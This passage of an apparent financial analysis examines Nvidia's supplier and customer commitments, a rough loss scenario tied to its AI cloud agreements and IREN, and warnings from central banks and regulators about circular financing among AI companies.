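Some published totals are even larger. Tunguz gave a total of $581 billion in August, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Nvidia's orders from its suppliers make up almost half of the first figure and more than 70% of the second. These orders don't help anyone buy Nvidia's chips, though they would hurt Nvidia if demand fell.

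As a rough example, suppose outside demand fell so far that Nvidia had to pay the full $36 billion under its AI cloud agreements and keep the $20 billion of leases it hopes to pass on, and that its $99 billion of equity investments lost half their value. Nvidia would lose about $106 billion, though most of the rent would be spread over many years. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so at that rate the loss would equal less than two quarters of profit.

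This supports the defenders' view that Nvidia can afford the risk. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told DW that the links between AI companies were real but the main funders' strong finances reduced the near-term danger. His argument applies better to Nvidia than to IREN, which is losing money and depends on outside financing. Tan considered rising interest rates a bigger risk, because many AI companies expect their profits to come years from now.

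Lost sales would hurt Nvidia more than failed investments. In the October quarter, it sold $47.5 billion of data center products to neoclouds and other buyers outside the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer. If those sales fell by half, Nvidia would lose about $95 billion in annual revenue, and the profits in the example above would be shrinking just as the bills arrived.

Nvidia acknowledges some of this risk. It warned investors in August that it might not be able to use or resell all the capacity it had committed to take under its AI cloud agreements.

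The total matters less to the critics than how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on its support for customers, which can't be calculated from public figures. Most of the $47.5 billion in revenue may come from customers that received no help from Nvidia. But a modest guarantee can support much larger purchases, so dividing Nvidia's commitments by its revenue could make its customers look more independent than they are.

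### Warnings from central banks and regulators

According to Capacity, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, named circular financing in its 2026 annual report as one of the three biggest risks to global financial stability, along with a collapse in AI investment and fragile government debt. Economists at the bank had published research in January showing that AI companies were moving from spending their own cash to borrowing.

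The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that growing links among AI companies, and between those companies and lenders, could make losses worse if share prices fell. In its November 2026 stability report, the US Federal Reserve described circular financing in a way that fits Nvidia's guarantees better than its rental from IREN.

These warnings are about the wider pattern, not IREN. Central banks mainly worry about what happens when many connected companies get into trouble together, so their warnings can be right even if each contract has a fair price and a real purpose.

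One of their concerns does apply to IREN's lenders. Capacity points out that a neocloud's revenue, debt and investment may all depend on the same few companies, which makes its credit harder to judge. IREN's Nvidia project has this weakness because a fall in demand for GPUs would reduce both Nvidia's income and the value of the lenders' collateral.

Separately, Nvidia said in August that competition regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea had asked for information about its sales, its investments and partnerships with AI model developers, and how it divides scarce supply among customers. Neoclouds without an Nvidia deal would want to know whether companies like IREN get chips sooner. Nvidia has not said whether any of the requests cover IREN.
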